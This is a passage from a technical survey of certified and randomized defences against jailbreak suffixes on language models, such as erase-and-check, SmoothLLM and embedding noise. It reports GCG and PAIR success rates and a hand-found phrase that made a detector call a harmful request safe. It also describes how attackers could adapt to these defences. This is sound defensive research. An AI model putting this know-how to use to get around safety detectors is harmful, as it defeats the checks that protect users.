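The figures for the random defences are only loose upper limits on their robustness. A search compares candidate suffixes, and if the defence draws new noise each time, it can rank them wrongly and fail even though many suffixes would work. Chen and colleagues found by hand that adding "do not answer this question" to a harmful request made their masked detector call it safe. The addition changes the request, so it isn't an ordinary jailbreak, but it shows that far fewer than twenty tokens can change the detector's decision.

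Noise can even help an attacker. When the attack put examples of compliance in the prompt, Vicuna refused 66% of requests without a defence, but only 30% with random masks and 16% with random tokens.

### Erasing a suffix

An older method, erase-and-check, gives a much stronger guarantee against added text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which also protects a detector. It runs the detector on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the detector flags any version, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful.

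If the attacker's suffix is no longer than the limit, one of the versions is exactly the original request. Any request that the detector recognises as harmful without a suffix therefore stays blocked, whatever tokens the suffix contains. With Llama 2 as the detector, this guarantee covers 92% of AdvBench requests. With DistilBERT, a small model trained for the task, it covers all 120 test requests. Without this protection, a GCG suffix of twelve tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

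The method works because missed attacks and false alarms don't need the same guarantee. Kumar and colleagues don't try to guarantee that harmless requests get through, because few people would alter their own harmless request to get it refused. With a limit of twenty tokens, though, a harmless prompt has 21 chances to raise a false alarm instead of one. In tests with Llama 2, 97% of harmless prompts still passed.

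Checking takes much more computation when the attacker can add tokens anywhere, because the system has to check the prompt with every possible small set of tokens removed. With DistilBERT, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. For a 40-token prompt with up to twenty added tokens, the system would have to check more than 600 billion versions. Erasing also can't restore words that the attacker has replaced or deleted. A role-play frame of 200 tokens would require a limit of at least 200 added tokens, which would create many more chances of a false alarm.

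### Changing characters in the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the chat model's answers instead of a detector. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and generates an answer to each copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the user receives one that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies, the method reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

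SmoothLLM calculates how likely its defense is to stop an attack. If each of ten randomly altered copies of a prompt independently has an 80% chance of getting a safe answer, at least five of the answers will be safe 99.4% of the time. But to calculate the chance for one copy, the paper assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails if k or more of its characters change and always works if fewer do.

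*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds. In its tests with GCG and PAIR, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. It therefore uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability after k changes. This is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about the attack, based on attacks already tried. An attacker who looks for a suffix that withstands more changes may violate it. A masking certificate, in contrast, covers every replacement of up to a certain number of tokens.

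The defence also makes answers worse. With twenty copies of the prompt, each with 5% of its characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Letting geometry back in

Counting treats all replacements alike, which is too cautious if an attacker may only use synonyms. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier certificate for this case by Ye and colleagues, which uses noise that randomly replaces each word with one from a list of synonyms that includes the word itself. Suppose the lists for the original word and the attacker's replacement have five words each and share four. Changing that one word can then lower the smoothed score by at most 0.2. If the lists are identical, the change can't lower the score at all.

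If a developer builds the lists from nearest neighbours in an embedding space, distance determines which replacements the guarantee covers. Words with opposite meanings, such as "East" and "West", could then end up on the same list. The guarantee also doesn't cover GCG suffixes, whose tokens aren't synonyms of anything in the request.

Noise can also be added directly to the embeddings. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) make ten noisy copies of the embeddings of a user's message. A vote across the copies decides each of the first twenty tokens of the answer. The model then continues from the original embeddings, because an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The table shows results for Vicuna-13B with noise that changes only the length of each embedding (σ = 1.0). The win rate here compares the answers with stored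 answers from Vicuna-13B.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Embedding noise | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Embedding noise stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM and degraded the answers less, but the model still followed far fewer instructions than it did with no defence. Hase and colleagues tested it on attack prompts that others had prepared against undefended models, so an attacker who knows about the noise might do better.

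They don't offer a certificate. In another version, which adds independent noise to every coordinate, GCG's success rate fell to zero at about σ = 0.04. The bound for normally distributed noise would apply to the vote on the first token. With p = 0.9, it gives a certified radius of 0.051 for the combined change to all the embeddings in the message. Half the tokens in BERT-tiny are at least twice that far from their nearest neighbour, so the certificate would probably cover few swaps even if Vicuna's embeddings are on a similar scale.

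The defence probably works mainly because prepared suffixes are fragile. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters often reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. Random noise can therefore disrupt a known suffix, but this doesn't guarantee that it will disrupt a new one.

### When token boundaries move

Like the embedding bound, the ℓ0 certificates don't cover changes that insert or delete tokens. The same text can also be split into tokens in different ways. For example, a vocabulary may contain "revolution" as a single token, but also "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A tokenizer normally chooses one standard split, which is usually the only one language models see in training, but someone who supplies tokens directly can choose another.

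In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on randomly split text makes them less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. They trained a Llama model with about a billion weights on puzzles about the letters in words, then changed how the questions were split.

| Training | Standard splits | Splits chosen to cause mistakes |
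|---|---|---|
| Standard splits | 94% | 6.1% |
| Random splits | About the same | 69.6% |

Training on random splits adds no computation when the model is in use. Putting ten randomly split examples in the prompt, without any training, helped much less. All the tests used question answering, so they don't show whether the method would stop jailbreaks.

Steger and colleagues also bound how much the output of a simplified one-layer transformer can change. The bound is proportional to √2 × ‖W‖ × √k, where k is the number of token edits and ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding matrix W. If ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, this product is also an upper limit on how far replacing k tokens can move the embeddings in total, because the one-hot vectors of two different tokens are √2 apart and W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖.

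In the three-token vocabulary, the limit for one replacement is about 9.7, although the largest actual distance is 5. The bound also includes a factor for how much attention can amplify a change, and the paper doesn't calculate its value for a real model.

### Guarantees for detectors and for answers

| Method | Protects | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks or tokens | Detector | About two replacements anywhere | Tiny threshold, very many runs |
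| Erase-and-check | Detector | Any suffix up to a chosen length | Extra checks and false alarms |
| Synonym noise | Classifier | Swaps within fixed lists | No protection against other swaps |
| SmoothLLM | Answers | Attacks that fit its assumption | Several answers per request, lower quality |
| Embedding noise | Answers | No certificate | Ten parallel runs at the start, lower quality |
| Random tokenization | Answers | A formula without measured values | Additional training |

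Computing the certificates of Chen and colleagues takes a million noisy copies per prompt, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Using such a detector would also take a lot of computation. If an attack has pushed the share of flagged copies down to the threshold, it needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag.

A guarantee for a detector protects users only if the system blocks every request that it flags. Guaranteeing the answers themselves would be more direct, but the tiny threshold that makes the detector certificates possible would guarantee only that at least one answer in 22,000 is safe. To guarantee a 90% chance of a safe answer after a single replacement, β would have to be at least 0.9, even if the model had answered every noisy copy safely before the change. The model would then write its answer from about a tenth of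 the user's request.
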